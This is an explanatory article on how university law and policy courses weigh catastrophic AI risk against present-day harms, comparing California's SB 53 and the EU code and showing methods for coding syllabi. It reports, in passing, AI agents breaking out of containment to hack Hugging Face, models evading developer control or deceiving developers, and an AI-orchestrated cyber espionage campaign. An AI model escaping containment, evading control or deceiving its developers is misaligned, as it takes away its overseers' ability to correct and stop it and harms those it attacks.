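# Catastrophic AI risk and present-day AI harms in law and public policy courses

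## The courses, the risks they cover and the dispute over emphasis

An AI governance course is a university course on how governments, courts and companies should regulate or oversee artificial intelligence. It is usually taught in a school of law, public policy or international affairs, and its materials include statutes, court cases, technical standards and AI developers' internal rules. Law schools also teach a larger number of courses on using AI in legal practice, which cover how to search case law or draft a contract with a chatbot and how to catch fabricated citations in its output. These do not count as governance courses, because a student can finish one without learning what any government requires of the company that built the chatbot.

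Governance courses attract law students, master's students in public policy and people who already have jobs. Harvard Kennedy School describes its course DPI-685 as an introductory class without prerequisites, for students of law, computer science, the social sciences or policy. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Governance, Safety, and Risk Assessment for Policy Makers* is for people who work, or expect to work, on AI in policy, law, governance or technology. Graduates go to law firms, regulators, legislatures, think tanks and the policy teams of AI companies, and people move between these employers. For example, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's AI safety law, lists one contributor who has since joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports, another who has joined the AI developer Anthropic, and an adviser who has joined its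 rival OpenAI.

A semester has about thirteen weeks, so a teacher who gives one to biological weapons has one fewer for facial recognition. A syllabus therefore in effect ranks problems, even if the teacher didn't intend it to. Students who will later draft or enforce rules learn from it which AI problems have law and evidence behind them and which they may leave to engineers or philosophers, although classroom discussion can depart from the syllabus.

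### Present-day harms and catastrophic risks

Present-day harms are documented or litigated injuries from AI, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, deception of consumers, defamation and deepfakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a typical teaching case, the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. The case has an identifiable victim, a known defendant and an old cause of action, negligent misrepresentation, so a law teacher can fit it into a class on torts or consumer law with little preparation.

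Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control over society. Much of the discussion is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and three risks come up repeatedly.

Weapons uplift is the added ability that AI gives a person or group to make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models would give such help, but regulators in other fields often act on findings of this kind.

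Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which nobody controls the system and there is no clear way to regain control. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) examined the episode in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The hack was far smaller than the scenario Bengio and colleagues describe, but it gives classes a real incident to study, whereas two years earlier teachers had to rely mostly on thought experiments.

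Power concentration means that AI lets a company, a government or a small group gain power that courts, elections or rivals can no longer check. The standard illustration is still hypothetical. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their firm's next AI system, which some of them begin to use to consolidate power. Traditional coups need many conspirators, any of whom may refuse to take part or reveal the plan. Capable AI could do much of their work for a handful of people, quickly and in secret, while the government can see little of what the company runs internally.

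### How California and the European Union define the risks

Two legal texts give these categories working definitions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 usually goes by its bill number, SB 53. The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws) combines three elements:

- a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm;
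- harm on a set scale: one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes property losses above $1 billion;
- one of three kinds of conduct by the model. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

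The definition excludes information publicly available in similar form from other sources, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Legislators chose the casualty figure, and an earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Researchers sometimes set the threshold far higher. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, and reserved "catastrophic" for outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An incident that killed 60 people would be "catastrophic" in California but "substantial", two levels lower, on their scale. Students who have read only one of the two texts can therefore use the same word for different events when they argue.

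The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns this definition into a procedure that companies may adopt to comply with the Act. Providers that sign must always assess four specified risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must also look for others. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they assumed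 only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties.

| Risk | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered: expert-level help in creation or release | Specified risk: enabling attacks or accidents |
| Cyberattack | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Specified risk: enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by human attackers |
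| Loss of control | Covered: the model evades its developer's or user's control | Specified risk: humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Manipulation of large populations | Absent | Specified risk |
| Power concentration | Absent | An example to consider, outside the four specified risks |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | Absent | Examples to consider, outside the four specified risks |

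Both texts cover weapons uplift and loss of control, but neither puts power concentration on its core list. The gap is wider in California. Suppose an executive uses an obedient model to help seize a state government. If a human supervises the model, and it neither evades anyone's control nor builds a weapon of the listed kinds, none of the three kinds of conduct has occurred, however many people die. The exclusion for lawful federal activity leaves another conceivable route to unchecked power uncovered. In the EU code, an appendix names concentration of power, alongside privacy, non-discrimination and child sexual abuse material, as an example that providers must draw on when they compile possible risks. A provider may still conclude that concentration of power is not a systemic risk.

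New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, has nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Law teachers can now cover weapons uplift and loss of control as they would any other regulated subject, using statutory definitions, reporting duties and penalties. Power concentration has no such text, so a teacher has to assemble the session from constitutional law, competition law and the law of military command. A course based only on the new statutes would leave the subject out, and expert opinion doesn't support that omission. The panel of Saeri and colleagues placed power centralization among the five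 most severe risks, and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from it within five years above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations in place. Those numbers are averages of belief, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The estimates are still a reason not to treat the absence of power concentration from SB 53 as a judgment that the risk is small.

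State officials said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold for a report under California's SB 53, Pho found, and the law's text makes their position understandable. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour). A break-in that harms only computers and data, and costs less than a billion dollars, can qualify only if the model deceived its own developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. After the hack, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader 2024 bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. Newsom then ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill,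 according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the state published next steps toward mandatory standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Because California's rules are still changing, a syllabus that assigns SB 53 needs to include a date for the law.

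### Cases on the border

The two groups of risks overlap, and several subjects that governance courses often teach sit in the overlap.

The law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, and a mistaken strike is a present-day harm with victims and, at least in principle, a responsible commander. Because these weapons are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, they fall outside both weapons uplift as defined above and the weapons clause of SB 53. They do bear directly on power concentration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists military power grabs among its mechanisms, whether by a foreign enemy, people at the companies that build the weapons, or leaders already in office. A session on targeting errors and a session on who could command an army without human soldiers might cover the same weapon system with almost no reading in common.

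Present-day and catastrophic cyberattacks differ mostly in scale. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Extorting a single clinic is an ordinary crime, but using the same skill against a power grid could pass the California threshold. It also matters who directs the model. If a criminal gang does so at every step, the attack doesn't meet the "no meaningful human oversight" test in SB 53, but the EU code covers it. I think that difference would make a good exam question, and a criminal law teacher could set it without taking a view on the future of AI.

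Election deepfakes raise questions of defamation and election law. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. The EU code also lists manipulation aimed at large populations as a specified systemic risk, the same category that covers nerve agents. SB 53 does not cover it. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but Bengio and colleagues found that real-world use for manipulation, though documented, was not yet widespread.

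Market dominance is the hardest of these cases to classify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes corporate concentration of power, which depends on data and computing resources, from state concentration, which works through surveillance and automated administration. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) links the corporate form to damage to democratic processes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one way a lead could become entrenched. If two countries follow the same growth curve a year apart and growth is steady at 10% a year, the leader's output stays 1.1 times the follower's. If growth accelerates to 100% a year, the same one-year lead means double the output.

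That arithmetic depends on growth speeding up, and even a large lead is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who claims that concentration leads to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail. A teacher can use this requirement to separate the two topics. A monopoly that a competition authority can still break up belongs with present-day harms, and it becomes catastrophic power concentration when the authority, the courts and the voters can no longer do anything about it.

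### Mention and examination

Counting topics does little to settle the dispute over emphasis, because the categories overlap. The Harvard Kennedy School description of DPI-685 lists topics ranging from privacy and fairness to artificial general intelligence, autonomous research and development, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This shows that the course covers catastrophic risks, but not how much time students spend on them. The Carnegie Mellon University description focuses on policy frameworks, standards and the comparison of privacy risk with AI risk. It names none of the three catastrophic risks, though the course's sessions on safety may well cover them.

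A third course, the Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, also at Harvard, is about the disagreement itself. It divides the field into accelerationists, who expect AI to improve human life dramatically; "safetyists", who worry about catastrophe; and skeptics, who doubt the claims of transformation and want attention on existing problems such as bias. Its speaker series includes a talk by Gabriel Weil on tort law as a tool for reducing catastrophic AI risk. In a session like that, students can discuss who would be liable, for what, and whether the threat of damages would change a developer's conduct if a disaster would cause more harm than any defendant could pay for. Three courses at two prominent American universities are too few to represent the field, but they show how differently a school can handle the same risks.

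The sources that teachers assign have also become more divided between the two groups of risks. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that most state AI laws and bills concern bias, discrimination or consumer matters. The frontier statutes concern catastrophe. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy and copyright along with the dangers of advanced models. The 2026 edition dropped those three topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier, so teachers now need a second survey to cover both groups.

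The dispute over emphasis is therefore more about how deeply courses cover catastrophic risk than about whether they cover it. Some critics hold that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and others hold that courses neglect the larger danger, but adding a line to a syllabus would satisfy neither group. Courses differ in whether they examine catastrophic risk as a policy problem, by tracing causes, weighing evidence and comparing options, or only mention it in passing.

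## How to measure what a syllabus emphasises

Emphasis is the share of a course's sessions, required reading and graded work devoted to a subject. To measure it, a researcher chooses which courses to study, collects dated syllabi, decides what to count, assigns each item to a risk, scores how deeply the course treats that risk, and has a second person code a sample. Education researchers have applied most of these steps to courses on the ethics of computing. The same methods work for law and policy schools, but the percentages from computing ethics courses don't apply there because the courses and students differ.

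### Choosing courses and collecting syllabi

The researcher has to define the population before searching, for example as every course on AI regulation that an accredited American law school offered in 2026. Defining it as courses that discuss AI risk would be circular, because that leaves out the courses that ignore the subject. The researcher then lists the schools, checks each catalogue, and records which schools have no such course and which have one but keep the syllabus private.

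For *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) started from a national ranking of 100 engineering institutions, searched each institution's website and then its teachers' own pages, and ended with 3,395 computing syllabi. Fewer than half of the institutions had put their curricula online, and Mittal and colleagues warn that the sample probably favours teachers who are comfortable publishing their materials. Because they started from a fixed list, readers can still see how much is missing.

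Searching the web for syllabi is quicker, but it doesn't show how the syllabi found differ from those missed. For *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) searched Google for "AI ethics course" and two similar phrases, checked the first ten pages of results for each, and kept 24 syllabi from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 22 came from universities in the top American category for research activity. Teaching colleges and evening programmes may teach the subject quite differently.

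A third way is to ask teachers to contribute, which is how Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado built a public list of technology ethics courses. About 50 of the courses were in computer science departments and the rest in law, philosophy, communication and other fields, according to techlib.cz's *Casey Fiesler's Tech Ethics Curricula Spreadsheet*. Two years after the list came a much-cited study by Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020). Later papers disagree about the study's size. *The AI Policy Module* (Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) gives 115 courses, while *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) gives 202. Fiesler and colleagues analysed the contents of 115 syllabi, and the larger number seems to include courses for which they had only basic details. Percentages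 from the study are hard to interpret without knowing which total they are based on.

The record for each syllabus should also include its term and, if possible, its version, because readings can change. Ferraro and Jaffer (2026), in *The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence*, tell their students at George Mason University's law school that the readings will probably change during the semester. At the University of Houston, Levine and Todd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, say their unit on state laws may be completely revised. The course website at the end of term is therefore better evidence of what the class read than a syllabus from the first week, which records a plan. Dates in the syllabus also need checking. Ferraro and Jaffer date one law firm's article to August 2026, almost four months after the class that discusses it, but the article's web address points to August 2025.

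### Choosing what to count

Class sessions are the easiest unit to collect, and they measure class time, which is teachers' scarcest resource. They are a crude measure, though, because one session often covers several subjects. Pages of required reading are a finer measure and show how much preparation a teacher expects. But a page of a federal court report holds far more words than a page of a news article printed from the web, so a careful study would count words.

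Graded work is the best evidence of what students have to master, and the hardest to find. Ferraro and Jaffer grade on a single exam, with some weight for participation. Levine and Todd base about 25% of the grade on a midterm and 75% on a final. Neither syllabus shows which topics the exams cover, so a researcher would have to ask for past papers. Similarly, in India, Mittal and colleagues found no documented assessment dedicated to AI ethics in any of the courses that taught it.

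Counting assigned books, as databases such as Open Syllabus do, works badly for these courses. The George Mason and Houston courses have no textbook, and their students read mostly court opinions, statutes, executive orders and articles. When teachers do assign books, they rarely choose the same ones. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 American syllabi. The most common main text, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, appeared in four, and *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in three.

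Once the unit is fixed, the researcher writes a codebook that gives each category a definition, an example that belongs and an example that doesn't. For governance courses, the categories would be weapons uplift, loss of control, power concentration, present-day harms, intellectual property, general background and "other". The codebook also needs a rule for readings that fit two categories. The coder can split the pages between them, count the pages under both or choose the main subject, as long as every course is treated the same way. Double counting makes the shares add up to more than 100%, which is harmless if the researcher discloses it.

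### A worked count of one syllabus

The George Mason course suits this exercise because Ferraro and Jaffer list a page count for each of the 50 readings for classes 1 to 12. In order, these classes have 44, 45, 52, 46, 41, 49, 43, 35, 45, 44, 23 and 33 pages of reading, a total of 500. The total excludes class 13, on the EU's AI Act, because its three readings have no page counts.

Classes 2 to 4 cover intellectual property and take 143 pages, or 29% of the total. Classes 5 to 7, titled "Alleged AI Harms", take 133 pages, or 27%. They cover product liability for chatbots, sexual deepfakes, discrimination, defamation, facial recognition and data privacy.

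The syllabus has no separate block on catastrophic risk, so its pages have to be added up from three classes. Class 8 has 18 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and 11 on a cyber espionage campaign that the AI developer Anthropic described as the first orchestrated by AI. Class 11 has 13 pages of California's SB 53. Class 12 has 3 pages on the safety of powerful models from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The total is 45 pages, or 9%.

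This total depends on several decisions that another coder could reasonably make differently.

| Rule for counting catastrophic risk | Pages | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Only readings under the headings "CBRN" and "Cybersecurity" | 29 | 6% |
| CBRN, SB 53 and the executive order, without cyber espionage | 34 | 7% |
| CBRN, cyber espionage, SB 53 and the executive order | 45 | 9% |
| The same 45 pages plus disinformation | 51 | 10% |
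| The same 45 pages plus the class on AI in war | 90 | 18% |
| The same 45 pages plus disinformation and the class on AI in war | 96 | 19% |

The class on AI in war makes the largest difference. Its 45 pages deal with autonomous weapons, a borderline case that could count as catastrophic through power concentration. Ferraro and Jaffer assign the Pentagon's AI strategy, its directive on autonomous weapons, the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross and three articles. None of the titles suggests a discussion of coups or unchecked power, so a coder who applies the definition of power concentration strictly would leave the class out. One seven-page article is about an Air Force drone that supposedly turned on its operator in a simulation, though the simulation never took place. Judging by the titles, this article is the closest of the class's readings to loss of control. Adding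 only those seven pages would give 52, or 10%.

Six of the 18 CBRN pages come from the 2023 executive order, and part of those six sets out the order's general principles, which also cover jobs, civil rights and privacy. A strict coder would therefore count only the 12 pages from a Department of Homeland Security report.

The count of 45 includes laws against catastrophic risk from the later classes on regulation, while the 133 pages for present-day harms come only from the three classes with "harms" in their title. Treating both groups alike means adding the laws on discrimination, chatbots, health care and deepfakes from classes 10 to 12. Colorado's AI Act has 25 pages, the Texas act has 19, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has 8, and four shorter state laws have 10 in total. These additions bring present-day harms to 195 pages, or 39%, making them the largest subject, ahead of intellectual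 property.

Depending on these choices, the course assigns from one and a half to more than four times as much reading on present-day harms as on catastrophic risk. Which topic gets more reading depends less on the coding. Present-day harms would still lead by 104 pages to 96 if a coder counted everything in the last row of the table as catastrophic, ignored the later statutes on present-day harms, and moved *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a 29-page opinion on cloned voices, to intellectual property. It is therefore safe to say that this course assigns more reading on present-day harms, but anyone who says it assigns three times as much should also state the coding rule.

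Counting sessions instead of pages changes the results only a little. Intellectual property and present-day harms each have three of the 13 classes (23%). Catastrophic risk has one (8%) if all of class 8 is counted, or two (15%) if the class on war is also included. The missing page counts for class 13 matter somewhat more. If that class had about 42 pages, the average for the other classes, catastrophic risk's 9% share of pages would become 8% if none of those pages dealt with it and 16% if all of them did.

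All these numbers describe one two-credit evening seminar at one law school in one semester.

### Why headings mislead

A researcher who codes hundreds of syllabi by their headings, without opening the readings, can badly misjudge what a course emphasises. The Houston course, which Levine and Todd teach in Fall 2026, is an example. Two of its nine units have titles that suggest catastrophe. Unit 2 is "Roko's Basilisk or Azimov's Nightmare". Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Unit 9, "Skynet Smiles", takes its name from the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Coding by title would put catastrophic risk at two units out of nine, or 22%.

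The first day of unit 2 covers privacy, manipulation of behaviour, opacity and bias in decision systems, all of them present-day subjects. On the second day the class reads a magazine article on the basilisk and material on rudeness to Amazon's Alexa, Japanese care robots, robot security guards, AI girlfriends and Microsoft's racist chatbot Tay. The day ends with autonomous vehicles and weapons. One of the two links under "Autonomous Weapons" leads to a page on autonomous vehicles, and the other to a bookseller's page for a book about autonomous weapons. Unit 9 consists of two sets of ethical principles that the Pentagon and the American intelligence agencies published in 2020, and the exceptions for law enforcement and national security in the EU's AI Act. The readings include some material on military AI but, judging by their titles, nothing on biological weapons or how a developer might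 lose control of a model.

Headings can also hide what a course covers. Ferraro and Jaffer put SB 53, the main American statute on catastrophic AI risk at the time, under "Transparency". Stated aims are no more reliable than headings. Ferraro and Jaffer's learning outcomes include thinking through the ethics of technologies that outperform humans or approach artificial general intelligence, but no class or sub-heading in the schedule is about that subject. A coder should work from the readings and use titles only to find them.

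A topic's position in the course is also worth recording. Computing teachers often leave ethics to the end of a course or include it only if time permits, according to Mittal and colleagues, who cite Garrett, Beard and Fiesler's *More Than "If Time Allows"*. At Houston, "Skynet Smiles" is the last unit before two overflow sessions and the review, so it is the unit most exposed to delays earlier in the term.

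### Scoring depth

Breadth is whether a course covers a risk at all, and depth is how thoroughly it treats that risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale that can be applied to syllabuses. It examines 684 proposed and enacted federal documents for the same 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked their expert panel about. A document scores 1 if it doesn't mention a risk, 2 if it gives the risk a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 if it describes clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more. Breadth is the share of all documents that score 2 or 3. Depth is the share of the documents scoring 2 or 3 that score 3.

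One of their rules, especially useful for syllabi, is that a document counts as covering a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. A description of how an agency works does not count as coverage of governance failure unless it also explains how the agency might fail. By the same rule, a session on the institutions of the EU's AI Act does not cover loss of control just because the Act's duties extend to that risk.

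Of the 684 documents, 112 mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and 48 of those (43%) treat the subject in detail. The share is the same for unfair discrimination (37 of 87). AI that pursues its own goals appears in 38 documents, 10 of which discuss it in detail. Power centralization appears in 21, and only one discusses it in detail, so federal documents do little to fill the gap that SB 53 leaves. These percentages rest on small counts, and an AI model classified the documents after a trial on six that human experts had also classified.

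A course needs a more demanding test than a law does, because a teacher can assign a detailed statute without examining the danger behind it. Five questions would separate examination from mention:

- Does the session set out a causal mechanism, that is, the steps from what the AI can do to the harm?
- Does it assign evidence, such as test results or an incident report?
- Does it examine a law or policy that someone could use against the risk?
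- Does it include a serious counter-argument, for instance that the risk is exaggerated or the remedy too costly?
- Do students do graded work on the risk?

Each yes earns one point, and the coder scores each risk separately. The test is a proposal, and nobody has checked whether higher scores correlate with better understanding. Weighting the five answers equally is also arbitrary, so a study should publish the individual answers along with the totals.

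At George Mason, CBRN weapons would provisionally score three points. The Homeland Security report probably contains a mechanism and some evidence, and the executive order is a policy instrument, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No reading's title under that heading suggests disagreement, and the exam questions are unknown. Autonomous weapons score better on counter-argument because the class reads the UN secretary-general's call for a ban alongside an article that rejects common beliefs about such weapons. Loss of control gets one point, for SB 53, and power concentration gets none. These scores are based on titles, so a coder would have to read the assigned pages to confirm them.

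The test somewhat favours doctrinal courses, which are built around existing cases and statutes. A court opinion usually contains facts, a legal rule and the arguments of both sides, so a single reading can earn several points. *Mobley v. Workday*, the discrimination case at George Mason, includes much of this in ten pages. But the assigned opinion decides a motion to dismiss, for which the judge assumes that the plaintiff's claims are true, so it shows how hiring software might discriminate but does not prove that Workday's did. A teacher of catastrophic risk usually needs three or four texts to provide the same material, so a fair comparison would score each session as a whole, regardless of the number of readings.

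A high score describes the teaching but doesn't measure what students learned. Weichert and colleagues gave computer science graduate students three lectures on AI ethics and policy, and surveyed 44 students before the lectures and 30 afterwards. Answers to only 6 of 14 statements changed significantly, though the students became more confident about discussing AI regulation.

### Checking the coding with a second person

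Since so much depends on judgment, a second coder should classify a sample of the readings without seeing the first coder's answers. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of readings that both put in the same category. It flatters the coders when a category is rare, because two people who hardly ever use a label will agree most of the time by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

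κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each applied the labels at random, but at the same rates as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In this invented example, two coders decide whether each of 100 readings is about catastrophic risk.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
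|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 8 | 4 |
| Coder A: no | 6 | 82 |

The two coders both say yes to 8 of the 100 readings and no to 82, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Coder A says yes to 12% of the readings and coder B to 14%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.017 of them and no to 0.88 × 0.86 = 0.757, so the expected agreement, p_e, is about 0.774. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56, which is moderate on a widely used scale. If coder B had never said yes, the two would still agree on 88% of the readings, but kappa would be zero.

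Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters here because few readings cover catastrophic risk. On the count of 45 pages, only five of the 50 readings on the George Mason syllabus do. That is too few for a stable kappa, so the second coder's sample should draw on many syllabi. If the two coders keep disagreeing about how to classify readings on autonomous weapons, they should write a clearer rule into the codebook and code a fresh sample.

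The published syllabus studies have mostly used looser checks. Hooper coded all 24 syllabi alone, and a second scholar then reviewed the decisions, with agreement of at least 70%. If both had used Hooper's four main categories at the published rates, 70% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.54. Independent coding could have produced lower agreement, because a reviewer who has seen the first coder's answer is more likely to accept it.

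Andrews and colleagues tried using AI in place of a panel of reviewers. They wrote a rubric of 20 criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini apply it in the roles of instructor, department chair, internal evaluator and external evaluator. Agreement among the four roles was only weak to moderate. When asked to count, the model reported more syllabi than the dataset contained, and the researchers had to verify its counts by hand. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model from 2024, so its miscounts are weak evidence about current systems. But even with a better model, the four roles would share one model's blind spots, so their agreement can't replace agreement between two people. A current model could still do a first pass through hundreds of syllabi, with human coders checking a random sample.

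### What the existing counts show

Of the published studies, Hooper's comes closest to comparing present-day and future risks. Hooper sorted 285 topics from the 24 AI ethics syllabi into four groups. "Here and Now", which includes bias, predictive policing and generative AI in education, had 127 topics (45%). "Beyond the Horizon", which covers artificial general intelligence, the singularity and other hypothetical scenarios, had 9 (3%). Those nine topics came from at most nine syllabi, so at least 15 of the 24 syllabi listed none.

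The codebook assigns topics to "Beyond the Horizon" because they are speculative, whatever the size of the harm, so the 3% should not be read as the share for catastrophic risk. A session on a real AI-run cyberattack would belong in "Here and Now", and one on safety standards for frontier models in "Practical Guidance". The coding scheme treats large-scale danger and distance in time as the same thing, which is one of the points the two camps dispute. A study of governance courses should record them separately.

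Labels are a similar problem in the Indian review. Mittal and colleagues found AI ethics in only 75 of their 3,395 syllabi (2.21%). About 60% of the 75 covered it in a single session, and 7% were entire courses on the subject. "AI safety and robustness" appeared in 16% of the 75, or 12 courses, compared with 42% for privacy, law and data governance. Safety here mostly meant reliable performance, resistance to adversarial inputs and secure behaviour, so a student could complete such a module without hearing about biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

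Older American studies found that teachers of computing ethics already favoured legal subjects. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* reports that a ranking by Fiesler and colleagues put law and policy first, privacy and surveillance second, and AI and algorithms only fifth. Their study came out in early 2020, before ChatGPT and any of the frontier statutes, and it covers courses whose main subject is ethics. But *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites a study in which only 12% of technical machine learning courses had any ethics content, and another in which 33% of 250 programmes required a separate course on computing ethics. Weichert and colleagues describe AI policy as almost entirely absent from computer science curricula. Law can therefore rank high among ethics courses even if most programmers are taught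 very little of it.

Few of the courses in these samples come from law or policy schools. Andrews and colleagues took 16 of their 24 syllabi from computer science departments and the rest from fields including law, public policy and biostatistics. They scored syllabi on features such as varied assessment and clear learning outcomes on fairness, so the scores don't measure how much a course covers catastrophic risk.

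*Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, by Javed, Nasir and colleagues, reports results for law separately. They started from the January 2021 version of Fiesler's list, added courses to make it more global, and analysed 166 syllabi from 105 universities with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together. The analysis produced five topics: media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications. Data security made up 45% of the content in law departments and 21% in computer science. None of the five topics corresponds to catastrophic risk, but the method would probably have missed a danger that came up in only a few syllabi, because it needs recurring vocabulary to form a topic. The figure for law is also based on only five courses, so one unusual syllabus could move it by up to 20 percentage points.

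## What law school courses assign

Many American law schools now teach something about AI, but the available counts combine courses on governance with courses on practice skills. In 2024 Bob Ambrogi of the legal technology site LawNext counted 99 AI-related courses at 62 American law schools, about 31% of the country's 200. He used a list that two law professors, April Dawson and Daniel Linna, maintain from other teachers' submissions. Some of the courses teach practical skills, some deal with law and policy, and a few cover AI only within a broader survey of technology. Ambrogi did not count the types separately.

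The total was also too low. Ambrogi knew of missing courses at Georgetown and Cornell, and the list omits Duke, Harvard, Santa Clara and the University of Texas at Austin, all of which offered an AI law course by spring 2026. Of the 62 schools, 40 had only one course, so one teacher's choices largely determined what students there could learn about the subject.

Surveys of schools give higher percentages but are weaker evidence. Reuters reported that more than half of law schools offered AI classes, based on an American Bar Association survey. LawNext pointed out that only 29 schools had answered, so the survey's 55% represented 16 schools, or 8% of the total. In a later Bloomberg Law survey, which schools completed between October and December 2025, 25 of 28 schools offered AI-focused courses, according to ABA Journal's *Law schools beef up artificial intelligence skills training*. Those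 28 are about a seventh of accredited schools, and they answered for a programme on innovation in legal education, so they probably teach more AI than the average school. The two counts therefore don't establish a rise from 31% to 89%.

The schools in the Bloomberg survey most often taught AI literacy, legal research and writing with AI, and legal ethics, which in a law school mostly means lawyers' own professional duties. Neither count gives the number of courses that teach only these skills. Some courses would be hard to classify, and a census of governance courses would have to decide whether to count them in full, in part or not at all. In *AI and the Future of Law*, for example, Choi (2024) divided a course at the University of Southern California between using AI in legal work and theories of how to regulate it. At the University of Florida, Nguyen (2025) expects students to write basic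 Python, and bases half the grade on a final exam, 30% on homework and 20% on discussion panels.

### What the casebooks cover

Teachers who are new to a subject often build a course from a casebook's chapters, so a casebook can influence more classrooms than any single syllabus. Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst wrote *Artificial Intelligence Law* on the premise that the field now has enough law for a doctrinal lecture course with a final exam. They emphasise cases, statutes and rules over theory and law review articles. The book grew out of a course Paul Ohm taught at Georgetown in Fall 2023. Other teachers have used the manuscript, and the printed first edition will be dated 2027.

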